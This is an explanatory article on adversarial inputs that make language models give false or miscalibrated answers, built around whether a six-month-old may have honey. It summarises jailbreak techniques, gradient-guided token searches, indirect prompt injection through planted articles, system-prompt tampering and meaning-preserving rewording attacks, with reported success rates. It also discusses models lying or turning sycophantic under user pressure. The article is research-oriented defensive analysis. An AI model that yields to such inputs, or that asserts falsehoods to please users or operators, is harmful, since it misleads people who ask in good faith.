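# Adversarial inputs that make language models say false things

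## What is an attack on truthfulness?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they answer most ordinary factual questions correctly. In an attack on truthfulness, an attacker tries to change this by writing some of the model's input, without altering the model itself. The attack works if the model then gives a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right, or gives the right answer with a badly misleading degree of confidence.

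Adversarial inputs, which are designed to make machine-learning systems misbehave, are older than chatbots. The classic cases come from image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, mentions altered images that led vision software to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The software was allowed to report speed limits, so the attack consisted only of making it give a wrong answer.

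With chatbots, most attention moved to jailbreaks. Developers use refusal training to teach models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building weapons, even when they are disguised. Trainers may show the model many harmful requests, each with a refusal to imitate, or have people compare the model's responses and then adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. Attackers craft jailbreaks to get past this training. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a prompt that bypasses a system's safeguards and draws out what the system would normally refuse to provide. The attacker may disguise the request as role-play or write it in a cipher. A successful jailbreak produces harmful compliance, meaning help or content that the developer wants the model to refuse.

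Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks and attacks on truthfulness under different goals. A jailbreak serves "misuse enablement", in which the attacker circumvents restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. Causing a false answer to a legitimate question is an "integrity violation", in which the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended job in a way that suits the attacker.

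The question "May a six-month-old baby have honey?" can serve as the example for most of what follows. The correct answer is no. Honey can contain dormant spores of the bacterium that causes botulism, and *Infant Botulism and Honey*, from the University of Florida's advisory service, UF/IFAS Extension, attributes the danger to spores colonising the infant's undeveloped gut. The California Department of Public Health's *When to Avoid Honey* advises giving none in the first year of life, since infant botulism can lead to paralysis and death without treatment. The department adds that honey does not cause most cases today and that it does not usually consider one exposure risky. The rule is therefore firm even though the danger from any one spoonful is small, and this difference will matter when discussing attacks on a model's confidence.

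### Fact, belief and statement

We can describe what has gone wrong in a false answer by comparing the fact (T), the model's belief (B) and the statement it makes (S). Accuracy is agreement between B and T, honesty is agreement between S and B, and truthfulness is agreement between S and T, whatever the model believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinctions and calls a system whose beliefs are true "undeluded". For the honey question, T is "no", which leaves four combinations of B and S.

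| Belief B | Statement S | Accurate? | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no | yes |

The second row is what people usually mean by a lying machine. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty, defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. The third row is a sincere mistake. The last row is an oddity of yes/no questions, where a model that believes the wrong answer and misreports its belief gives the right answer by luck.

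People disagree about whether language models believe anything in the human sense. Ren and colleagues use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing is pressuring it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a six-month-old can have honey, gives twelve months as the youngest safe age, and leaves honey out of a menu for an eight-month-old. In this sense, it believes that babies should not have honey. If it answers "no" but then includes porridge with honey in the menu, it has no clear belief on the matter, and the concept of honesty no longer clearly applies.

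Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give honesty a mathematical form. For a question about some unknown Y, a statement S is honest when no other answer y looks more probable to the model, given what it has observed:

P(Y = S | observations) ≥ P(Y = y | observations), for every possible answer y.

Honesty of this kind requires only the model's best guess, so a model that puts 51% on "no" and 49% on "yes" is honest when it answers with an unqualified "no", even though the lack of qualification misleads. Confidence therefore needs a separate standard, calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The words "given what it has observed" also cover crafted inputs, since the model observes them. If such an input shifts the probabilities far enough, the model can say something false and still be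 honest.

Evans and colleagues had a related worry when they argued for holding AI systems to truthfulness rather than to honesty alone. A system that stands to gain from saying something false can satisfy a strict honesty rule by coming to believe it. A truthfulness rule prevents this, and anyone who knows the facts can check whether a system follows it without first working out what the system believes. Truthfulness is also the more useful standard for the parent with the honey jar, because a false answer doesn't become more helpful when the system believes it.

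These words have no fixed meanings in the literature. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions of honesty that variously include accurate information, calibration and self-knowledge. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), uses "truthful" to mean that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", which is honesty under the definitions above. A claim that a model "is honest" or "is truthful" can therefore refer to any side of the triangle.

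Two other common terms, hallucination and sycophancy, do not each correspond to one side of the triangle. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) uses "hallucination" to mean the confident generation of false facts. The mismatch is usually between B and T, because the model has the fact wrong, or has no stable belief and produces something plausible anyway, such as an invented percentage of honey jars that contain spores. This can happen without an attacker. Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user thinks or wants, at the expense of truth. The term names a cause, and the resulting mismatch can be between what the model believes and what it says, or between B and T. A model may still believe that honey is unsafe but say otherwise to please a parent, or it may treat the parent's insistence as evidence and change its belief too.

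### The test for an induced falsehood

An induced falsehood is a false statement, or a misleading level of confidence, that a crafted input produces in a model that does better on the plain question. The simplest test compares the model's answers to the same question with and without the crafted input. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked plainly whether a six-month-old may have honey, but "yes" when the question is placed inside the crafted input. Asking the plain question rules out ignorance, since a wrong answer doesn't count as a successful attack if the model has never answered the question correctly.

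Researchers on jailbreaks compare conditions in the same way. Maple and colleagues submit each harmful request plain and then disguised, and subtract the share of acceptable responses under attack from the share without it. The same subtraction works with correct answers:

drop in truthfulness = P(S = T | plain question) − P(S = T | crafted input).

Comparing how often a model answers falsely with and without the crafted input is more reliable than comparing one answer of each kind, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a model gets the plain question wrong one time in ten, some crafted inputs will appear to succeed by chance.

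In the formula, T has to stay the same in both conditions. If an input changes the child's age to fourteen months, it changes the question, and "yes" is then a reasonable answer, because the risk is very low for healthy children after their first birthday, according to *Honey—never for babies under age 1*, from Quebec's public health institute (INSPQ). Fiction is a similar case. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates agreement with the real world from agreement with a context that may be invented. If honey cures all infants in a fairy tale, a model that reports this has made no error about the tale. A model may also reply to the crafted input with "please ask a doctor". This lowers the share of correct answers but isn't a false statement, so a careful study has to count it separately.

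The test does not show whether the attack changed B or only S. Finding out would require asking the model neutrally while the crafted text is still in its context, since asking in a fresh conversation only recovers the belief it had before. Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that announce new evidence from their benchmark because such prompts may update the model's belief or make it less certain. That is the right choice for a study of lying, but a study of truthfulness under attack has to include these prompts, because the parent gets the same wrong answer whether the attack changed B or only S.

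### Who writes the input, and who ends up misled

A chatbot receives text from several sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and says that these instructions can conflict. A company that builds a product on someone else's model (the operator) usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes whatever the user types. The model may also read web pages, documents and e-mails. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many security problems to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. All this text reaches the model in one stream, so a stranger can give it commands through a web page.

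When the user writes the crafted input, it is not obvious that anyone is a victim. A parent who badly wants to hear "yes" may push the model into saying it and be misled, without thinking of this as an attack. Another user may want the false answer for other people, and post the chatbot's endorsement of honey in a forum for new parents. A third may ask for a wrong answer to use in a quiz, knowing that it is wrong, in which case no one is deceived. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) calls acts of this kind, such as reading a text aloud, non-assertive because they do not present the content as the speaker's own claim. The quiz answer is therefore not dishonest, even though S differs from T.

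The operator's position is different because the user ordinarily does not see the system prompt. Suppose a honey seller runs a shopping assistant and instructs it to assure customers that the product suits all ages. The same words were harmless in the quiz, but here a parent receives them as a sincere answer. *Beyond Jailbreaks* (Zhou, Yang and Wang, 2025) considers an attacker who tampers with the system prompt to mislead users in this way. The parent could not tell whether the attacker or the operator wrote the instruction.

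The remaining author is a third party who controls something the model will read. The seller might publish an article on infant nutrition and wait for chatbots to retrieve it. If the material contains planted instructions, Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect prompt injection, and they point out that the victim is often the system's own user. A planted article doesn't have to contain instructions, because a false sentence in a trustworthy tone may be enough.

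Evans and colleagues divide responsibility in a similar way, among developers who build systems that do not robustly aim at the truth, principals who instruct a system to say false things, and outside sources that feed it misleading information. They would mostly excuse a system misled by an outside source, since it was probably not negligent. That seems too lenient for the honey case. They judge negligence by whether the system could feasibly have recognised that the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, and a model that answers the plain question correctly has already shown that it could.

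### Five ways at the honey question

Rewording is the mildest attack. The attacker asks about "a baby of half a year", misspells a word or two, switches language, or buries the question in a long message about weaning. None of these changes affects the facts about botulism, so T stays the same and a model with a firm belief should give the same answer each time, a property known as invariance. If the answer changes, either the belief was less firm than the plain question suggested, or the wording led the model to say something it doesn't believe.

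A planted false claim gives the model a reason to say something false. The input might mention in passing that pasteurised honey is safe for infants because heat destroys the spores, and then ask how much to give. The claim is plausible but wrong. INSPQ warns against giving babies honey, pasteurised or not, and against cooking with it for them. This kind of input is the most likely to change B, so a model that accepts the claim may be honest but untruthful. It is also harder to identify what went wrong than with rewording, because a good assistant should take new information into account. The model's mistake is giving a bare assertion more weight than its own better knowledge.

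User pressure may add no information. Suppose a parent asks whether a baby can have honey, and the model answers "no". The parent replies that this is ridiculous because grandmother gave honey to five children, and asks whether the model is sure. Five healthy children are very weak evidence about a rare illness. If the model now answers "yes", it is being sycophantic. It probably still has the right belief, though a long enough argument could change that belief too.

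An attacker who instructs the model to answer falsely doesn't try to persuade it. The honey seller just uses the system prompt to tell the model to answer "yes". If the model complies, B still matches T, but S doesn't match B. This is the clearest case of dishonesty among the five, as long as the parent takes the answer as sincere.

An attack on confidence targets verbal confidence, the level of certainty that the model states in words or numbers. The attack can leave the answer unchanged. For example, the model may still say no, but a crafted input makes it add that the evidence is thin and that it is only 55% sure, which a tired parent may read as permission. An attack can also make the model overstate a risk that the California department describes much more calmly, so that it declares botulism nearly certain after one spoonful and frightens someone needlessly. Or the attack may pair a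 wrong "yes" with 95% confidence, which removes the parent's last reason to check.

### Where a jailbreak differs

In all five cases the parent's question is reasonable, and a model should answer it. In a jailbreak, the request is the problem. If someone uses a role-play to ask for a working nerve agent recipe, a correct reply does the most damage. The model should never give that reply, even though it is accurate, honest and truthful. Zhou and colleagues cite criticism that many apparently jailbroken replies pose little danger because they get the facts wrong, whereas with the honey question the factual error causes the danger.

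Zhou and colleagues doubt that refusal training helps with harmless-looking questions, because it typically relies on unsafe keywords or explicit bad intent, and a question about feeding a baby has neither. This argument is plausible but incomplete, since a model might learn to detect the manipulation instead of the topic. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers may train systems to recognise signs of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when its content is benign. Such a system might also reject a disguised question about giving a baby honey. That would avoid a falsehood, but the parent would still not know that honey is unsafe for babies.

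One input can also be both kinds of attack. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a leaflet persuading new parents that honey is good for babies. A developer may well want the model to refuse, in which case writing the leaflet is harmful compliance. The leaflet is also an induced falsehood if the model answers correctly when asked directly whether honey is good for babies. The person who requested the leaflet knows it is false, but the parents who pick it up at the clinic don't.

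## Why might induced falsehood be the same failure as harmful compliance, and why might it not?

The honey leaflet is both harmful compliance and an induced falsehood, but it doesn't show whether the two failures have the same cause. If they share a cause, training a model to resist jailbreaks also makes it harder to trick into false answers. Otherwise, a model could become very hard to jailbreak and remain just as easy to mislead about honey.

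Some researchers treat induced falsehood and harmful compliance as the same failure to ignore irrelevant text. Others see induced falsehood as a separate problem of honesty. It may instead be mostly ordinary error, which would fade as models improve.

### How researchers first explained jailbreaks

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in safety training, one of which they called "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. One of their attacks told the model to avoid the usual wording of refusals. GPT-4 then complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests, but with none when the prompt encouraged that wording instead.

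The other weakness is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training contains, so it can understand requests in forms that the safety training never covered. GPT-4 complied with about a third of the harmful requests when they were in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both explanations from *Jailbroken* (2023), and reports that attacks combining several techniques support mismatched generalization.

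Competing objectives could easily explain false answers too. If a model has learned both to be accurate and to please people, those aims conflict when a parent insists on hearing that honey is safe for a baby. Mismatched generalization explains false answers less well. The model learned about botulism from the same broad training that taught it to read Base64, so if it can decode an encoded question about honey, it can probably answer it correctly.

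Wei and colleagues distinguished jailbreaks, which aim to bring out unsafe capabilities, from older attacks that aim to cause errors. They also tested one kind of falsehood, in which the model invents personal details about itself, but used only two prompts. Several of their jailbreak methods, including Base64, worked on both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues counted such inventions among the behaviours that developers train models to avoid, so this failure is closer to a broken refusal than to a wrong answer about honey.

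### One failure of invariance

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, make the case that induced falsehood and harmful compliance are the same failure. They compare a model that wrongly agrees with a user's stated opinion to one that refuses to help build a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Both models respond well to the plain request but change their response because of text that should make no difference. They argue that some alignment problems are better seen as failures of consistency than as failures to find the best response.

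We can write the requirement as an equation:

response(request + irrelevant text) = response(request).

The right-hand side is "no" for the honey question and a refusal for the bomb request. On the invariance view, this difference is unimportant because the model already behaves correctly in both cases and only has to keep doing so. But the equation does not require the plain response to be correct. A model that always recommends honey for babies satisfies it, and Irpan and colleagues warn that training for consistency could make a model consistently unsafe.

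If the invariance view is right, the same attack methods should work on both failures, and robustness to one should carry over to the other. There is some evidence that the same methods work. Zhou and colleagues adapted a jailbreak technique in which one model repeatedly rewrites a question until another gives a convincing false answer. It succeeded on 86% of questions with GPT-4o and nearly all with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 33% with Claude 3 Haiku. They also adapted a method that uses the model's gradients to search for a string to append to the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the best single string worked on 61% of questions, and at least one of the strings worked on 95%.

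This is weaker support than it seems, because an attacker can aim an automated search at almost any output, so the search could cause two failures that have nothing else in common. Vassilev and colleagues likewise observe that many prompting techniques work across attackers' objectives. When Zhou and colleagues adapted the refusal-suppression trick, they also had to specify which answer was correct and demand the opposite, since true answers, unlike refusals, have no standard wording to forbid.

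If training a model only to resist jailbreaks also made it resist false claims about honey, that would be stronger evidence of a shared weakness, because it would be hard to explain otherwise. Irpan and colleagues don't settle the question, because their main experiments train and test the model on each failure separately.

The invariance view also depends on knowing which text is irrelevant. A fictional frame is irrelevant to whether a model should explain how to build a bomb. But a model that learned to ignore everything a parent adds to the honey question would ignore not only a false claim about pasteurising but also a change in the child's age, which can change the right answer. Invariance therefore describes rewording and bare insistence better than it describes planted claims, which the model has to evaluate.

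### A separate failure of honesty

The main argument for treating induced falsehood and harmful compliance as separate failures is that only harmful requests have a safe default reply. A model can refuse every harmful request in the same way, but the acceptable reply to a factual question depends on the question.

*Jailbroken* counted any refusal of a harmful request as a good outcome and didn't grade the accuracy of replies that complied. A model could therefore score well just by recognising that something was wrong and declining, even if it also refused harmless requests. Claude v1.3 got a perfect score against the role-play attacks because it refused every harmful request, though under those attacks it also refused a harmless control question.

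No defense that simple works for factual questions. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark has 413 basic questions, each with one version where "yes" is the dangerous answer and another where "no" is. A model that always answered "no" would be right half the time. To do better under attack, it has to keep answering according to the particular fact each question asks about.

If a model assigns a very high probability to honey being unsafe for babies, the reply "I'm not sure, please ask a doctor" misrepresents its confidence, even though it may seem safe for any question about babies. The reply would also suit an attacker who wants to stop parents from finding out about the danger. A refusal works against a jailbreak because the developer wants to withhold the information, whereas here the parent needs it.

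The two failures also tend to have different victims. The person who writes a jailbreak usually wants the forbidden reply, while a parent misled by a planted article asked in good faith. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which planted instructions made systems summarise sources incorrectly, give information the attacker chose or hide certain sources. Training a model to be suspicious of users' requests does little to prevent this, because the model should help the user and doubt the document. Filters for harmful requests have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that their questions passed one such filter more easily than typical jailbreak prompts did.

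If this view is right, refusal training should do little for truthfulness. The MASK benchmark gives some support for treating honesty as a separate problem. Ren and colleagues compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them, using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −100% when two rankings are exactly opposite to 100% when they are identical. Training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more under pressure. These results separate honesty from knowledge but not from resistance to jailbreaks, which the view also requires.

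"Honesty" is also too narrow a term for this failure, because a planted claim can lead a model to give a false answer sincerely. The argument about safe defaults applies to sincere errors too, so the best version of this view covers all failures of truthfulness, including dishonesty.

Zhou and colleagues trace jailbreaks and induced falsehoods to the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness, which suggests a single cause. But they also call for training that enforces truthfulness alongside safety, which would be unnecessary if safety training already protected both. The honey question doesn't seem to involve this trade-off, because a plain "no" is both the safest and the most helpful answer. The trade-off appears only if "helpful" means doing whatever the input asks. In that sense, an instruction to answer falsely resembles a jailbreak, but a misspelled question doesn't.

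### Ordinary error

Models may fall for crafted inputs because they know too little or reason too poorly, which is also why they get hard questions wrong. A model that thoroughly understood botulism would reject the planted claim that pasteurising honey makes it safe for babies, even without special training in honesty. On this capability view, induced falsehood should become less common as models improve, and alignment researchers would do better to work on something else.

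The main evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the work on MASK. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They gave each model a capability score, which was a weighted combination of its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to choose the weights so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. For 26 chat models, the capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on various safety benchmarks.

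One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to bring out common misconceptions. Scores on it had an 81.2% correlation with capability, about the same as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA is largely another measure of accuracy.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
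|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on altered text (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Calibration (root mean squared error) | 20.1%* |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three attack sets) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% |

*Correlation with accuracy on a single test of knowledge. Higher benchmark scores always mean safer behaviour.

AdvGLUE is the closest of these to an attack by rewording. It adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language tasks. The original tasks had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so altering the text barely changed the correlation. This is good evidence for the capability view when the attack only changes the wording.

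The lower half of the table is evidence against it. More capable models were more sycophantic, and their calibration was only weakly related to how much they knew. But the calibration result depends on the measure. The Brier score, a common alternative, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as appropriate confidence. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to sycophancy both fell as capability rose, which is slight evidence for a shared weakness. But both could also have fallen because more capable models follow users' cues more closely.

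*Safetywashing* is therefore the best evidence for the capability view, though Ren and colleagues do not defend that view. They list the claim that truthfulness is just a synonym for accuracy among several "dubious intuitive arguments" that need testing. After testing it, they suggest that their results on sycophancy could lead to better measures of honesty.

TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE measure how often a model is right, whereas an induced falsehood involves a drop from the model's performance on the plain question. These benchmarks therefore don't directly test the capability view, because accuracy under attack can rise with capability while the drop gets larger. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of plain questions correctly and 50% under attack, while a stronger one answers 95% and 80% correctly. The stronger model is more accurate under attack, but the attack lowers its accuracy by fifteen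 percentage points instead of ten.

Past trends are also an uncertain guide. Ren and colleagues note in the MASK paper that TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, then rose with still larger models. The models in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the trend in sycophancy could have reversed since. But scale alone may not reverse it, because Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from what training rewards, not from model size. If training rewards agreeing with users, a larger model may just become better at agreeing.

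### How NIST and OpenAI sort the two failures

NIST's catalogue separates integrity violations from misuse, but this seems to be weak support for the honesty view, because Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under both headings and two attacks with different goals can exploit the same weakness. The catalogue also excludes inaccuracy that arises without an attacker, so it covers a wrong answer about honey only if someone caused it. Even then, its examples of misleading information mostly involve planted instructions. Its example of an integrity violation by a user is manipulating an AI agent's tools, so a parent who argues a chatbot into saying "yes" has no obvious place in the catalogue.

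Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, show what a developer considers worth finding and fixing. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, if the text makes the agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least half the time. The announcement doesn't mention false answers. A planted article that makes ChatGPT recommend honey for a baby would probably have to qualify under a clause allowing case-by-case rewards for flaws with a direct path to user harm and a specific fix.

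The public programme excludes jailbreaks too, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry safety questions, and the company has since run a similar programme for GPT-5.6.

Elsewhere, OpenAI groups the two problems together. Its policy for assigning CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, excludes both jailbreaks and hallucinations. TechTarget quotes an OpenAI bounty page that says such issues don't suit a bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This reason is practical and doesn't show whether the failures have a common cause.

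Experiments can test the three views more directly, since they predict different results:

| What to test | Invariance view | Honesty view | Capability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using jailbreak methods to induce false answers | They work about as well as they do for harmful requests | They work only when adapted to target the answer | They work mainly where the model's knowledge is weak |
| Training a model only to refuse harmful requests | Induced falsehood falls | Little change | Little change |
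| Training a model only to keep true answers under pressure | Jailbreaks become less effective | Little change | Little change |
| Making a model more capable, with no training aimed at either failure | No clear prediction | Induced falsehood persists and may grow | Induced falsehood shrinks |

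## Can rewording a question, with its meaning unchanged, produce a false answer?

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can produce a false answer, at least in the models researchers have attacked so far. Rewording is also a clean test of the invariance view because it adds no new claims or instructions.

It is much harder to say how often rewording produces a false answer. A program that tries thousands of wordings will find some that change the model's answer, but many of these also change the question's meaning. Researchers also count some answers as failures even though they are not false.

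### The first attacks used nonsense

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, took general-knowledge questions, such as who founded Apple, and wrote a false answer to each by changing part of the true one. They then searched for an input that would make the model give that false answer. They used the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible swap of a token (a word or piece of a word) would raise the probability of the false answer. They tried a random sample of the most promising swaps, kept the best and repeated the process.

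One version of the attack swapped a limited number of tokens in the real question. It succeeded on 92% of questions with Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 54% with LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Another version started from random tokens and succeeded on 81% with Vicuna and 31% with LLaMA-2. Longer random strings worked better, and the rate for LLaMA-2 rose from 23% with ten tokens to 65% with thirty. All these percentages match whole numbers out of 26, so the test set was probably very small.

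Yao and colleagues had no reliable way to measure meaning directly, so they limited the swaps to try to preserve it. This didn't work very well. The altered questions are full of stray fragments, and one asks where the Second World War started instead of when. Vicuna answered that the war began in 2022.

Yao and colleagues also offer a proof that hallucination is a basic property of these models. They argue that an attacker who can freely change the numbers representing the input can get any output from an attention block, one of the components of a model. But the proof replaces every token's numbers with those of the desired output, which amounts to replacing the whole question, so it doesn't cover small changes in wording.

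An attacker doesn't need to choose the false answer in advance. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, a method that adds a string of tokens after the question. BEAST builds the string from continuations to which the model assigns high probability, which keeps it somewhat readable, and selects strings that lead the model to give answers that would normally have low probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, human raters found that the share of wrong answers rose from 37% to 52% for Vicuna and from 41% to 53% for LLaMA-2.

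The raters also found that 22% of Vicuna's answers under attack were irrelevant to the question, compared with 2% of LLaMA-2's. When GPT-4 judged relevance instead, the figures were about 55% and 40%. It is therefore unclear how often BEAST made the models give false answers rather than irrelevant ones.

### Keeping the question the same

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SECA* that these prompts reveal little about how models fail in ordinary use, because few people would type any of them. They also object to two kinds of fluent prompt. One tells the model to answer the honey question falsely, so a model that does so is only following instructions. The other changes what the question asks, so a different answer may be correct.

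A common way to check whether two sentences mean the same thing is to turn each into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. This is too lenient. "May a six-month-old have honey?" and "May a sixteen-month-old have honey?" are very similar sentences with different correct answers. Later researchers therefore require equivalence, which means that each question entails the other. If q is the original question and q′ is the rewording, then:

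Eq(q, q′) = 1 if q ⇒ q′ and q′ ⇒ q, and 0 otherwise.

The attack is then a problem in constrained optimisation. Among all the rewordings that satisfy the constraint, the attacker wants the one that makes a false answer most likely:

q* = argmax P(false answer | q′), subject to Eq(q, q′) = 1.

Liang and colleagues add a second constraint, that the rewording must be coherent, because people can often understand a garbled question that they would never write. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, study models that answer from a supplied text c. They replace the probability of a false answer with an expected score H, which is higher when the answer y has less support in the text:

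q* = argmax E[H(q′, c, y)], subject to Eq(q, q′) = 1.

An attacker could also choose H to reward misleading confidence instead of a wrong answer.

Nobody can list every equivalent wording, so the attacker has to search. The best method depends on how much of the model the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can use its gradients to choose which words to change. In a grey-box attack, the attacker sees only the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The attacker can use these to tell whether a rewording has made the false answer more likely, even if the model still gives the true one. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the replies, and typically has one model propose rewordings and another score the replies.

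### Questions answered from memory

In SECA, a grey-box attack, one model proposes rewordings of a question, and the attack keeps those that make the target model more likely to choose a particular wrong option. A second model removes any that it judges not to be equivalent, and the process repeats with the best of those left. Liang and colleagues tested SECA on 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. All seven target models gave the correct option the highest probability on each of these questions before rewording. The attack succeeded on a question if, at least once in 30 tries, the target chose a wrong option and gave a false or misleading explanation for it.

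With the original wording, Llama 3 3B failed on 48% of questions by this measure, and SECA raised this to 80%. The rate rose from 64% to 81% for Llama 3 8B and from 10% to 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The baselines are high because a single error in thirty tries counts as a failure. A model that made an error on just over 2% of tries on every question would fail on about 48% of questions. The rewording therefore accounts only for the increase over each baseline, which is still substantial.

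GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano usually failed on fewer than 10% of the original questions, and SECA raised their failure rates by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. It was less effective in subjects that depend on recalling facts, such as law and philosophy, than in those that require reasoning. The honey question mostly tests recall, so it would probably be one of the harder questions to attack. The successful rewordings tended to be longer than the originals and to use more varied vocabulary.

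Rewording a question can increase hallucination somewhat even without a search for the most effective wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusionist's Prompt*, had GPT-4o rewrite each TruthfulQA question using one fixed set of instructions, which made the questions harder to read, less formal and less concrete. GPT-4o also scored the answers for hallucination from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 3.9 to 6.1 for LLaMA-2, from 4.2 to 5.5 for Vicuna, from 2.9 to 4.8 for a version of GPT-4o and from 2.5 to 4.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving GPT-4o Google search results made almost no difference to its scores.

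But the rewritten questions often don't mean the same thing. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.66, on a scale where identical questions score 1 and unrelated ones scored 0.07. One published example turns a question about what the best medicine is into a question about whether anyone has discovered it yet. Making the questions less concrete, by replacing plain words with metaphors, emojis and the like, was enough to produce most of the effect, and this step is also the most likely to change what a question asks. The experiment therefore shows that models do worse on obscurely worded questions, but not that they fail on questions with the same meaning.

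### Questions answered from a supplied text

Many chatbots look up documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot that has just retrieved the health department's page on honey doesn't need to rely on its training data about botulism. Sharma and colleagues tested whether rewording a question could still make such a model answer incorrectly. They kept the retrieved text fixed, so that a new wording couldn't lead the system to a different page, and had the models always choose the most probable next token, which removes the randomness that raised SECA's baselines.

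They attacked five open models with between one and eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, and five closed ones. An answer counted as faithful if the supplied text supported it. The attack success rate was the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful after an equivalent rewording:

attack success rate = (faithful before, unfaithful after, Eq = 1) ÷ (faithful before).

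Most of the attacks were adapted from jailbreaks. On the open models, their success rates varied widely across models and datasets:

| Attack | How it changes the question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps tokens, guided by gradients | 0–27% |
| AutoDAN | Swaps words for synonyms | 0–11% |
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites it, using a judge's feedback | 4–48% |
| SECA (grey-box) | Rewrites it, guided by the target's probabilities | 15–61% |
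| SRA | Keeps it intact and adds up to three tokens | 6–82% |

SRA was often the most successful attack, but it isn't really a rewording because it adds text to the question. Sharma and colleagues treat the added text as harmless because it contains no information, but they caution against comparing SRA directly with the other attacks. In one example, the added token looks like the label of the first option in a quiz. Llama 3.2 1B responds by inventing the other options and choosing a wrong one.

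The gradient-guided search did poorly once it had to preserve the question's meaning, and its questions still read unnaturally. Methods that use a language model to rewrite the whole question did better. These results are some evidence against the invariance view's prediction that jailbreak methods should work about as well for producing false answers. All of these methods also needed a new objective before they could be used to produce false answers.

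Sharma and colleagues attacked the closed models with PAIR and a black-box version of SECA. The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after the SECA attack, with 100 questions per dataset.

| Model | Company filings (FailSafeQA) | General topics (ANAH-v2) | Deliberately false texts (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 → 84 | 100 → 86 | 86 → 48 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98 → 72 | 100 → 78 | 84 → 42 |
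| GPT-5-mini | 94 → 72 | 100 → 76 | 72 → 22 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96 → 82 | 100 → 90 | 92 → 38 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98 → 46 | 100 → 60 | 82 → 36 |

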